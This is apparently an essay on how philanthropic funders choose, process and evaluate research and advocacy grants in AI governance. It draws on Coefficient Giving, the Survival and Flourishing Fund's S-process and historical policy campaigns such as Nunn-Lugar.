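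These uncertainties multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, a testing law would cut that chance by a hundredth, and a grant raises the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point. The grant then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1 per cent, the law cuts it by a thousandth, and the grant adds 0.1 percentage points, the grant's chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 million. A reasonable person could hold either set of beliefs, yet the results differ by a factor of 1,000.

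*Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?*, a forum post, points out that Open Philanthropy had spent $828 million on catastrophic risks without publishing a detailed model of them. Such models might help a funder choose between AI and malaria, but they would help less in choosing between research and advocacy on AI. If both grants aim at the same law, the chance of catastrophe affects their value equally, so estimating it doesn't help the funder choose between them. The funder needs to estimate how much each grant would improve the law or its chance of passing, and whether the law would help at all.

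### When success could do harm

Policy grants can do damage as well as fail to achieve anything. A clumsy campaign can set back a good policy, or a campaign can succeed in getting a bad policy adopted. The second risk involves sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

Muehlhauser explained in 2020 why this problem shaped Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He had encountered this kind of doubt more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment.

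He showed the effect with a simple calculation. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of creating 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units in expectation. Now add a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units

The grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value has halved, so each unit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. Funders who practice hits-based giving can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire.

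We can extend the example to compare advocacy with research, using invented numbers. Suppose an advocacy campaign still has a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good, and let *h* be its chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 40 − 100*h*. Suppose also that the funding bar is 25 units per $1 million, and that a research grant of the same size has a 10 per cent chance of creating 200 units and no chance of doing harm, which gives it an expected value of 20 units.

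| Chance of harm, *h* | Value of the campaign | Does the campaign clear the bar? | Which grant is worth more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 40 | Yes | Campaign |
| 10 per cent | 30 | Yes | Campaign |
| 15 per cent | 25 | Only just | Campaign |
| 20 per cent | 20 | No | Equal |
| 30 per cent | 10 | No | Research |

The campaign falls below the 25-unit bar once its chance of harm passes 15 per cent, and research becomes the better grant above 20 per cent. Doubt about a campaign is a reason not to fund it, but research still has to be worth its own cost. Here the research grant is also below the bar and would need a 12.5 per cent chance of success to reach it.

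Research can be worth more when it helps a funder decide which campaigns to avoid. Suppose a study could reliably predict whether the campaign with a 20 per cent chance of harm would backfire. The funder could cancel the campaign if so, which would raise its expected value from 20 units to 40. The study would add 20 units by improving one $1 million campaign, and 200 if the same finding guided ten. Its value therefore depends on how much advocacy money would follow its results, and is zero if nobody would act on them.

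Open Philanthropy's grants fit this reasoning. It funded research on which goals would help, by groups such as GovAI, then part of the University of Oxford. It paid for training and advice for governments, and for scholarships and career advice that brought people into the field. It also funded research and advocacy for goals it had come to think were good, such as better methods for making sure advanced AI systems work as intended.

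Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals in 2020, because his team's views were still changing. In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving described a similar preference for AI work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". In the example's terms, these grants have a low *h*. A funder with this preference would favour advocacy for modest goals, such as paying for more government experts on AI, over advocacy for sweeping rules whose effects are harder to predict. It may therefore miss large reforms that would have been worth the risk.

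### Is research harmless?

Research can also do harm, contrary to the assumption in the example. A study might wrongly conclude that a safety test catches every dangerous ability in an AI model. Legislators could then require the test and let companies release any model that passes it. A biology paper could reveal how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, asks whether a proposed project might contribute to the development of more dangerous systems.

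Even a small chance of harm makes a large difference. If the research grant also had a 5 per cent chance of doing 200 units of harm, its value would fall from 20 units to 10. Research would then beat the campaign only if the campaign's chance of harm were above 30 per cent.

Research can also arrive too late to inform a decision. If the study had an even chance of appearing after the vote it was meant to inform, and had no later use, its value would again fall to 10 units. Some research also stops short of practical advice. Coefficient Giving wrote in the same letter that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI for safety work and a plan for funding that work.

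Waiting for research has its own harms, which grantmakers can easily overlook because they don't suffer them. Coefficient's estimate for the lead scanner counted eight years of faster progress as a benefit. By the same logic, a funder that delays a useful policy should count the years of delay as a loss.

Suppose the campaign's 100 units of benefit would come from a law that does 10 units of good a year for ten years. The funder can act now or wait for a study that will reliably reveal any harm. Each year of waiting loses 4 units in expectation, because the campaign has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the chance of harm is 20 per cent, acting now is worth 20 units, and waiting is better if the study takes less than five years. If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, acting now is worth 35 units, and waiting is better only if the study takes less than 15 months.

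These limits favor research, because few studies could settle the question as reliably as they assume. A political opportunity may also close while research is under way, and people who expect transformative AI within a few years have even less time to wait. Sign uncertainty is a good reason to fund research before advocacy when the chance of harm is substantial, a study could soon reduce the uncertainty, and someone would act on the answer. If a policy already looks likely to help, the remaining uncertainty is a weak reason to keep funding research on it.

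### Funders who start from rights and power

Some funders start from social questions rather than the chance of a catastrophe. The European AI & Society Fund pools money from 17 foundations and wants to loosen large technology companies' control over AI. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* sets out a plan to build up technology and social justice groups, bring them more money without corporate ties, and help them and their funders work together. The American foundations in the Humanity AI coalition also start from social questions, such as what AI does to democracy.

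These aims change what counts as success. The European AI & Society Fund recently awarded 15 project grants for work such as defending workers' rights, holding data centre operators accountable for environmental and social damage, and fighting AI-enabled profiling of black and migrant communities. Its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* cites grantees' court victories and advocacy in 2025, many of which took years of continuous work. The fund's strategy also includes keeping existing legal protections, so a group that stops a government from weakening a law has succeeded even though the law stays the same.

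A catastrophic-risk funder might give a group general, unrestricted support because it trusts the group to find the best way to reduce a risk. For the European fund, strengthening the groups is itself part of the goal, because it wants them to have more collective power over how AI develops.

Research matters too, but more often as support for a position. A study showing that a profiling system treats migrants unfairly can help win a court case. The funder has less need to find out whether ending the unfair treatment would be good, so uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm rarely blocks it. Some uncertainty remains, because a costly new rule might drive out small companies and leave the largest ones more powerful, which the fund itself would consider a failure.

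A catastrophic-risk funder and a rights funder could support the same campaign for outside testing of AI models and later disagree about whether it worked. The catastrophic-risk funder would ask whether the tests kept dangerous models from causing harm. The rights funder might be satisfied if the law let the public see the results and hold companies to account, even if no company ever withdrew a model. Rights funders can often see their results sooner, but they have no common unit for comparing them. It is hard to say, for example, whether a court victory for workers was a better use of money than one against a data centre operator.

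## How does a proposal become a grant?

A funder can apply its criteria to a proposal only if someone has time to evaluate it. At Coefficient Giving, an applicant has to convince a staff member, who then has to convince senior colleagues. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one enthusiastic evaluator out of six can be enough to secure a grant. Open calls and regranting can be faster, but the funder has usually chosen the topic or the range of grant sizes in advance.

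### Convincing a staff member

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself instead of waiting for them to apply. Its *Grantmaking Process* divides grantmaking into five stages, though some teams regularly skip the first.

Suppose a Washington group wants $600,000 to brief congressional offices on testing AI models. A grantmaker who likes the idea talks to the group, then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If they agree it is worth pursuing, the grantmaker investigates what the group plans to do, what could go wrong, and how it would use a larger or smaller grant. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the group's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

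The grantmaker then writes a fuller case for senior leaders, who often decide within one or two weeks without asking the group for anything more. If they approve the grant, Coefficient recommends it to Good Ventures or another partner, which does the legal checks and pays. More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that Coefficient's leaders approve are funded. The grantmaker usually checks on the group's progress after payment, often every six months. If the grant is eligible for renewal, a new investigation begins as it nears its end.

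The decision therefore rests on a written case from the grantmaker, not the applicant. Hazell (2026) describes this in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team. A grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months on a subject may not look that way to a chief executive with many other duties, so grantmakers spend much of their effort arguing for grants internally. This favours groups whose work a grantmaker already understands and can explain to others.

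Renewals often skip the first stage if the new grant isn't much larger than the old one, and some senior staff can spend small budgets without the standard approval.

Coefficient can also support projects that involve lobbying, probably because some of its partners are public charities rather than private foundations. It usually requires written reports for these grants, which it doesn't do by default for others.

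### The call for AI governance proposals

Until 25 January 2026, groups could also respond to an open call from Coefficient Giving, its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. The call covered six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of how AI might develop. Applicants could propose research, training programmes, general support for an existing organisation, or other projects, such as a conference or a database of AI incidents.

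For a first grant, Coefficient typically preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a renewal. It suggested that people with smaller projects try other funders first. It also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and held requests for general support to a higher standard than requests for a single project.

The call allowed advocacy but had no category for it. For five of the six subjects, Coefficient described the work it wanted as "developing and vetting" policies, legal frameworks or other mechanisms. The sixth was research on strategy. An advocacy group could ask for general support, where the standard was higher, or apply under "other projects", where Coefficient expected a lower success rate. The call therefore leaned towards research, but this is weak evidence about Coefficient's grants as a whole, because most begin with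 a grantmaker's own search.

The published targets for the call, together with Coefficient's usual timings, show how long an applicant might wait.

| Step | Applicant's time | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Up to 1 hour | 1 week for most, 3 at the slow end |
| Full proposal | 2 to 6 hours | Up to 3 weeks |
| Investigation | About 20 hours | 1 to 3 months |
| Decision by senior leaders | Usually none | 1 to 2 weeks |
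| Payment to a US non-profit | Some paperwork | About 3 weeks (median for 2024) |

If every step ran slowly, the money would arrive after about 24 weeks. A simple application that moved quickly might take ten weeks. Universities wait longer for payment, a median of 50 days in the United States and 76 days abroad.

### Why Coefficient turned to active grantmaking

Coefficient closed the call to free its staff for active grantmaking, which means deciding which projects should exist and recruiting people to run them. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance team, said this was because his team had come to expect transformative AI sooner and hadn't received good applications to fill some important remaining gaps. His examples included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

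Active grantmaking differs from ordinary, or passive, grantmaking in degree. Hazell notes that grantmakers who receive a proposal can reshape it by suggesting a new hire, expanding one part of the budget, or making later payments depend on milestones. Active grantmakers start earlier. A grantmaker might notice that nobody is explaining AI testing to state legislators, write a plan for a group that would, and pitch it to several possible founders. The grantmaker could also ask an existing grantee to take on the work.

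This can help people who would be good at a job but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a forum post, criticises passive grantmaking because it requires every applicant to both have a good project idea and be the right person to carry it out. An experienced lobbyist might run an excellent AI campaign without knowing which AI policy most needs one.

Active grantmaking also depends more on the funder's view of what is missing. If Coefficient's staff underrated public campaigning, they would be unlikely to design a campaign group, but an outsider could still propose one through an open call. So whether the change helps research or advocacy depends largely on who decides where the gaps are.

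Muehlhauser acknowledged that active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, and said he would rather have had enough staff to keep the call open too. Coefficient's biosecurity team, by contrast, ran an open call, inviting expressions of interest of up to 500 words until 11 May 2026, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*.

### The S-process

For each grant round, the funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) agree on six temporary evaluators, called recommenders, to read the applications. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for simulation, because recommenders and funders use an app to see how the money would be divided under their current judgments. They revise those judgments over a series of meetings, and the funders have the final say.

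For each application, a recommender states how much the first dollar would be worth and how quickly the value of further dollars would fall, rather than voting yes or no. Economists call this a marginal utility function. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, the funders specify similar functions for deferring to each recommender, so recommenders they trust more can direct more money.

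In the 2021 round, the app then had the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it assigned $1,000 of a recommender's share to the applicant that person valued most at the margin, and it continued until the money ran out.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose there is $400,000 to give, and the app assigns it in steps of $100,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering a research institute and an advocacy group. They give each further $100,000 the following values:

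| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, research institute | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana, advocacy group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, research institute | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben, advocacy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The funders trust both equally, so each directs $200,000:

1. Ana's first $100,000 goes to the institute, which she values at 10.
2. Ben's first $100,000 goes to the advocacy group, which he values at 9. Ana has already covered the institute's first $100,000, and he values its second at only 6.
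3. Ana's second $100,000 goes to the institute again, at 8.
4. Ben's second $100,000 goes to the advocacy group, at 7, because he values the institute's third at only 4.

Each applicant receives $200,000. If Ben had been the only recommender, he would have split his $200,000 evenly between them. Because Ana is already paying for research, he can put his whole share into advocacy.

The advocacy group gets half the money even though Ana considers it worthless. If the funders averaged the two recommenders' values instead, the institute's four steps would be worth 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the advocacy group's would be worth 4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Funding the best four steps would then give the institute $300,000 and the advocacy group $100,000. If both recommenders had to approve every grant, the advocacy group would get nothing. If the funders gave Ana more weight, letting her direct $300,000 and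 Ben $100,000, the institute would again get $300,000.

The S-process therefore favours applicants with one strong supporter over applicants whom everyone mildly likes. This should help advocacy groups, since people often disagree about whether a campaign is wise, but it also makes it easier to fund a campaign that backfires. Ana's zero could mean that she thinks the advocacy group is useless or harmful, and the app would divide the money the same way in either case. To stop the grant, she would have to persuade Ben in a meeting or get the funders to step in.

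Recommenders have little time to settle such disagreements. Zvi (2025), a blogger who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

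The fund's schedule also limits who can use it. For the 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set a deadline of 22 April and planned to announce its recommendations in September. An applicant can submit only one application per round. Groups that need money sooner can separately request a "speculation grant", which the fund can consider before a round ends. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, by a forum commentator, praises the fund but finds the S-process better suited to organisations than to individuals who need small sums.

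A round's budget can change after the round begins. The fund planned to give $14 million to $28 million in the 2026 main round but recommended more than twice the top of that range. The recommenders' functions make such a change easier to handle because they already assign a value to further money for each applicant.

### Open calls and regranting

Smaller funders have tried to make decisions faster. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals on how middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan could help make AI safer. Its call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take less than an hour. Astralis accepted applications until 23 October and assessed them as they arrived. It expected to reply within four weeks and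 make a final decision within eight.

That is much faster than the slow end of Coefficient's process for similar sums. The call invited researchers, writers, builders and conveners to apply, and it included work on helping middle powers recognise what is at stake, which is closer to advocacy than drafting policy is. But applicants still had to fit a topic the funder had chosen. Hazell, who left Coefficient to join Astralis, drafted the call with one other person, so it also involved some of the same judgment about gaps that active grantmaking requires.

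The platform grantmaking.ai ran a round for much smaller projects that July. *USD1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with three reviewers. People who applied by 13 July had priority, and the organisers aimed to make every decision by 28 July. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page says Manifund would distribute the money and individuals could apply without a legal entity.

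The organisers set aside $100,000 of the budget for regranting, in which a funder gives individuals money to pass on to projects of their choice. On grantmaking.ai, this money was for the people who wrote the best comments on other people's applications. The remaining $900,000 could pay for between 18 and 180 grants. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the platform exists partly because a large funder would find it expensive to investigate that many small grants.

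Regranting favours people whose work the regrantor already knows. Zvi thinks this is often the best way to give, because someone with local knowledge can support good work that outsiders would struggle to assess. For example, a former congressional aide with a regranting budget might know which advocates other aides trust. But regranting also excludes people without the right contacts. Regrants are also small for advocacy, since $50,000 would cover only part of an experienced lobbyist's yearly salary.

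### Why good groups still need money

Good groups still struggle to raise money even when funders have plenty of it. Muehlhauser attributed this to a shortage of grantmakers. In May 2026, while recruiting for Coefficient, he wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

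Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of about $17 million to $33 million a year. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

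Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and was evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, doubted this explanation. He named five organisations, including MATS and the AI testing group METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund's temporary recommenders direct millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient could use the same quick method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

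Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group could need money even when Coefficient thought well of it:

- The group might want other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient, but money from other sources is scarcer.
- It might be able to do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's funding bar.
- It might have found new uses for money soon after a Coefficient grant. Coefficient can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
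- It might be waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant, with no staff free to do so soon.

Only the last two reasons are about staff time. More grantmakers could make a grant more cost-effective only by helping a group improve its plans, and they couldn't make the group independent of Coefficient. Other donors could give it that independence, which is one purpose of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes these pledges, in which a funder promises to match outside donations up to a set amount, for example at two to one.

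Muehlhauser also rejected the comparison with the fund's recommenders. Coefficient had private information that made it doubt some of the fund's grantees, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. Most of the staff time he hoped to add would go to strategy and active grantmaking, which a temporary recommender can't do in a month or two.

This largely answers Alexander's dilemma. A quick method can work for giving more money to well-known groups without helping to create new ones. But it doesn't fully explain why money for well-known groups would sit unused. If a group like METR or MATS meets the bar and only lacks a recent review, Coefficient could approve a larger grant on less evidence and accept a few more mistakes. The shortage of grantmakers therefore results partly from how carefully Coefficient chooses to investigate.

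Suitable recruits are also scarce. Muehlhauser said Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned, although some roles suited recent graduates. It also needed experienced managers before it could take on more junior staff. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Hazell was encouraging people to become grantmakers, so both had reasons to emphasise the shortage. The closure of the AI governance call is stronger evidence, because Coefficient gave up a source of applications to save staff time.

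### Short deadlines and private results

Opportunities for advocacy can end before a grant arrives. SB 1047, the California bill on AI developers, was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed in late September. If a group had applied for a grant the day the bill was introduced and the process had taken 24 weeks, the money would have arrived in late July, leaving about two months to campaign. A research group's study can also come too late for a vote, but it may still inform the next bill.

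The timetables are documented, but their effect on advocates is inferred. Groups with unrestricted money can start a campaign immediately and apply for more later, so the wait matters most for new groups and those that depend on project grants. These groups were also the least likely to win general support through Coefficient's call, which favoured organisations with a proven record.

Faster procedures also exist, including Coefficient's discretionary grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an earlier scheme that promised most applicants an answer within 60 days and let separate evaluators fund urgent requests immediately. These procedures could solve much of the timing problem if advocates can get enough money through them.

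The shortage of staff time may also affect advocates more than researchers, because checking a reputation with a dozen officials takes longer than reading a few papers. Hazell doesn't say whether the proposals that Coefficient rejected for lack of time came more often from advocates. Some direct evidence suggests that evaluators rely on other people's opinions rather than checking for themselves. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund turned down the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, one recommender told the group that he or she was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Those people may have known the group's work well or preferred a rival.

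Coefficient also turned the group down. It praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and found its lobbying record too weak. It said it had an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations, partly because gifts to them get less favourable tax treatment. So a funder may ask an advocacy group for more evidence than it would ask of a research group. The rejection doesn't establish that the group had successes it couldn't reveal.

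A written case is also harder to make when results are confidential. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe publicly, though he doesn't say how many involved advocacy. Zvi complains that people do worse work when they constantly have to justify it to funders, but he is thinking mainly of creative people and researchers. Advocates may be better than most at making a case for themselves, since persuasion is their job.

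How much confidentiality hurts an advocate probably depends on who reads the application. An advocate who persuaded a committee's staff to close a loophole in a bill could lose the staff's trust by claiming credit in public, but could tell a Coefficient grantmaker in private and suggest someone on the committee to call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient does publish the purpose of each grant and its reasons for making it by default, but grantees can ask to see a draft first. The organisers of grantmaking.ai originally planned to make every application and review public, but by the time the round opened, they had decided to let applicants keep some sensitive details private.

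## How can a funder tell whether a policy grant worked?

After a grant ends, the funder has to decide whether to renew it and what to learn from it. Suppose a foundation paid a group to brief congressional offices on testing AI models, and Congress passed a testing law two years later. The briefings may have persuaded a few undecided legislators. But other groups were briefing the same offices, an accident may have alarmed voters, and the largest developers may have dropped their opposition. Even then, the law might do nothing to reduce the risk. If Congress passed no law, the group could still have done excellent work on a bill that had no chance of passing that year.

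Results can also take years. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health funder, began a programme against smoking in 1991 and was spending about $20 million a year on it by 1993. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky writes that neither tobacco policy nor smoking rates seem to have improved much until after 1996. An evaluator in 1995 would probably have called the programme a failure.

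Past results are a poor guide to future ones because opponents copy tactics that work or learn to resist them. Teles and Schmitt note that flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but became nearly useless when everyone started doing it.

### Trained judgement or objective evidence?

Teles and Schmitt's 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares the successful campaign for US health care reform with the campaign for cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Environmental groups spent more than a decade on cap and trade. They united behind one policy, won support from large businesses and had help from a former vice president whose film won an Oscar, but the bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may explain most of the difference in outcome.

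Teles and Schmitt see evaluating advocacy as trained judgement, more like the work of a foreign intelligence analyst than a scientist. The analyst reads official statistics, talks to insiders of varying honesty and forms a view from all of it. An evaluator likewise needs to know the politics of the issue and have contacts who trust them enough to admit problems. Teles and Schmitt think this knowledge matters more than the evaluator's formal method.

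They also advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants instead of single projects. If each of ten independent grants has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten will fail is 35 per cent, even if the funder chose well. With 50 such grants, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A small funder may therefore learn little from its results. Even a large one may learn less than these figures suggest, because many of its grants may depend on the same Congress and fail together.

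Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates instead of acts of advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organisation notices political changes, attracts good people and drops tactics that have stopped working. This suits general support grants, but outsiders can check little of this assessment, and a grantmaker who likes an organisation can always blame its failures on bad luck instead of poor judgement.

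Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King of the Walton Family Foundation replied to Teles and Schmitt in *Advocacy Isn't Soft*, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They argue that funders can evaluate advocacy with independently verifiable evidence. Walton requires each advocacy project to start with a logic model, a plan that connects the grantee's activities to the changes it expects. The grantee then specifies who will achieve what, how much, by when, and what evidence will show it. For example, an AI policy group might promise that its two policy staff will brief 20 congressional committee offices by June, with a meeting log as evidence. Grantees can amend these targets through a formal process.

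Walton's main example is the New Teacher Project, an education non-profit. In 2009 the group published a Walton-funded report on how school systems rate nearly all teachers the same. The US education secretary, Arne Duncan, soon cited it in a speech. Holley, Carr and King call this clear and objective evidence that the group was having an impact. The citation shows that the report reached Duncan, but he may already have held the view he used it to support.

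Walton made that first grant before it had a formal evaluation framework. The group also changed its research question partway through, which changed the report's audience and recommendations. Targets set at the start might have measured the wrong things, so the option to amend them is very important.

In *A shield not a sword*, a 2023 interview with the consultancy Firetail, Teles and Schmitt looked back on their article. Teles said they had wanted to help people resist funders who demanded proof in advance that a campaign would work. He criticised "vanity metrics" such as downloads, which Walton had used to measure interest in a later report by the New Teacher Project. He supported measurement that helps an organisation improve its own work, but worried that it becomes an audit once donors start looking at it. Schmitt advised funders to evaluate things they want to know.

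The two sides therefore disagree less than their articles suggest. A funder can use Walton's targets to check whether a grantee did what it promised. To judge whether the work changed a decision, the funder needs other evidence and someone who knows enough about politics to interpret it.

### How evaluators follow a campaign

The research firm Mathematica combined several kinds of evidence when it evaluated four programmes to expand health insurance in the United States (Foster, Harrington and colleagues, 2016, *Lessons About Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy Across Multiple Campaigns and Foundations*).

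| Programme | Funder | Years | Spending | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering Kids and Families | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | 1999–2007 | $150 million | All 50 states and Washington, DC |
| Consumer Voices for Coverage | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation | 2008–2015 | $44 million | 26 states |
| Insuring America's Children | Packard Foundation | 2006–2017 | $85 million by 2015 | 19 states |
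| KidsWell | Atlantic Philanthropies | 2011–2016 | $29 million | Seven states and ten national groups |

**Interim measures** track the steps that should come before a new policy. In one of Mathematica's logic models, advocates first mobilised local consumer groups, which then had to get a seat in policy discussions and get their views into proposals. An evaluator can check each step to see where a campaign stalled. But a campaign can complete every step and still fail. Teles and Schmitt warn that an early victory can do harm, because it may alert opponents or let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

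**Timing analysis** compares the dates of a campaign's activities with the dates of policy decisions. It can disprove a claim of influence if the decision came first, but it can't prove one. For KidsWell, Mathematica counted 822 activities in seven states over three years, an average of more than three a month in each state, so almost any decision would have come soon after some activity. The evaluators therefore recommend focusing on events closely connected to a decision, such as an important meeting with a policymaker.

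**Interviews with policymakers** gather the views of the people advocates were trying to persuade. Mathematica interviewed legislators, governors' staff and agency leaders on both sides of each issue. It asked open questions and had them rate a group's involvement in a policy on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very". In some states, officials said consumer groups had made a strong effort but that hospitals and insurers had drowned them out. Officials are more likely to be candid if the interviewer is independent and keeps their answers confidential. Even so, they may not know why they changed their minds, or may prefer to credit their own judgement.

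**Reputation among peers** can show funders which groups other advocates and officials listen to. Teles and Schmitt think this is probably the most important evidence and the hardest to get. Peers may judge rivals for the same money too harshly and friends too generously, and advocates exaggerate their own importance. Funders who asked Washington insiders about the Center for AI Policy faced the same problem.

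To reduce bias in grantees' ratings of themselves, Mathematica averaged three ratings of each coalition's skills, on a scale of one to five, from the grantee, the programme's national office and Mathematica itself. Grantees tended to give themselves higher scores than the other two did. Mathematica also surveyed coalition members to map which organisations worked together. Such a map can identify well-connected groups, but it doesn't show whether they persuaded anyone.

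**Contribution analysis** combines these kinds of evidence to assess whether a grant helped cause a result. The evaluator sets out the theory of change, checks the evidence for each step and considers other explanations. Foster and colleagues don't use the term, but they reason in much the same way about a campaign in Texas to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more adults. The advocates won support from groups as different as churches and chambers of commerce and made an economic case for the policy. Similar efforts seemed to help in other states, but Texas still refused. The evaluators concluded that the refusal reflected the state's elected officials more than the quality of the campaign.

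That conclusion is plausible, but an evaluator could excuse any failed campaign by blaming politics. The comparison with other states makes that explanation more credible here but doesn't prove it, because the states that expanded Medicaid may have been easier to persuade from the start.

Contribution analysis also doesn't quantify a grant's effect. Foster and colleagues don't estimate how many people gained insurance because of the $308 million spent on the four programmes. Atlantic Philanthropies, whose programme was one of the four, supported the article, and two people there commented on a draft. A full evaluation of this kind would also be out of proportion to a $200,000 grant, for which a funder may be able to justify only a few confidential calls to officials.

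### Evaluating research grants

The simplest sign that policymakers used a study is a citation in a bill, a regulation or a speech. But a citation doesn't show that the study changed anything, because officials often look for research that supports what they have already decided. A study can also shape policy without being cited, for example when a committee aide copies a paragraph from a think tank's draft.

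Evaluators can also look for the ideas a grant promoted. When the consultancy ORS Impact (2021) evaluated the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants, it had analysts search congressional language for nuclear terms and policy solutions. This method can find ideas that spread without credit, but when several groups were promoting the same idea, it can't show where a legislator found it.

A better test is to ask officials what they did differently because of a study. One official might say the study led her to change a clause in a bill, while another might say it gave her an argument for a position she already held. The first answer is stronger evidence of impact, though a good argument can also help pass a law.

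Some research influences policy only years later, when an official remembers an idea or a researcher takes a government job. A funder can start from a new law and trace its ideas back to their sources, but this finds only research that someone used. To learn how often research succeeds, the funder has to start from a full list of its old grants and see what became of each.

Counting adopted policies also undervalues research that finds a policy wouldn't work. A funder could instead write down its expectations before a study and compare them with its views afterwards. Suppose it thought a proposed AI test had a 70 per cent chance of catching dangerous abilities, and the study lowered its estimate to 30 per cent. If the funder then cancelled a $1 million campaign to make the test compulsory, the research grant would have worked even though no law changed.

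### Who deserves credit for Nunn-Lugar?

The Nunn-Lugar Act, the nuclear law that Muehlhauser cited as a philanthropic success, is a good case for process tracing, in which an evaluator reconstructs events in order and looks for evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. The historian Benjamin Soskis compared foundation reports, academic studies and participants' recollections (Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*). They give this sequence for 1991:

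| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August | A coup against the Soviet president fails. Senator Sam Nunn visits Moscow and concludes that the United States must help keep the weapons under control. |
| Late October to mid-November | Four Soviet officials and analysts come to Washington to ask for help in storing and dismantling weapons. |
| 13 November | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw a plan that combined such help with humanitarian aid. |
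| 19 November | David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, brings Ash Carter and other experts to Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter presents his team's report, then stays to draft a bill with the senators' staff. |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. |
| 25 November | The Senate approves the Nunn-Lugar plan by 86 votes to 8. |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it into law. |

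The sources disagree on some details. Carter and his colleague William Perry date the Senate vote to 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving, so 25 November is more likely. Participants also differ on which senator's office hosted the first briefing. These errors are harmless, but they are a reason to check participants' memories of who persuaded whom against documents from the time.

The failed Nunn-Aspin plan offers a rare comparison because it contained many of the same provisions as the Nunn-Lugar bill that passed. Opposition in Congress defeated the earlier plan less than two weeks before the successful vote. The briefings took place in between, and several senators changed their position. Nunn and Lugar called this the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had experienced.

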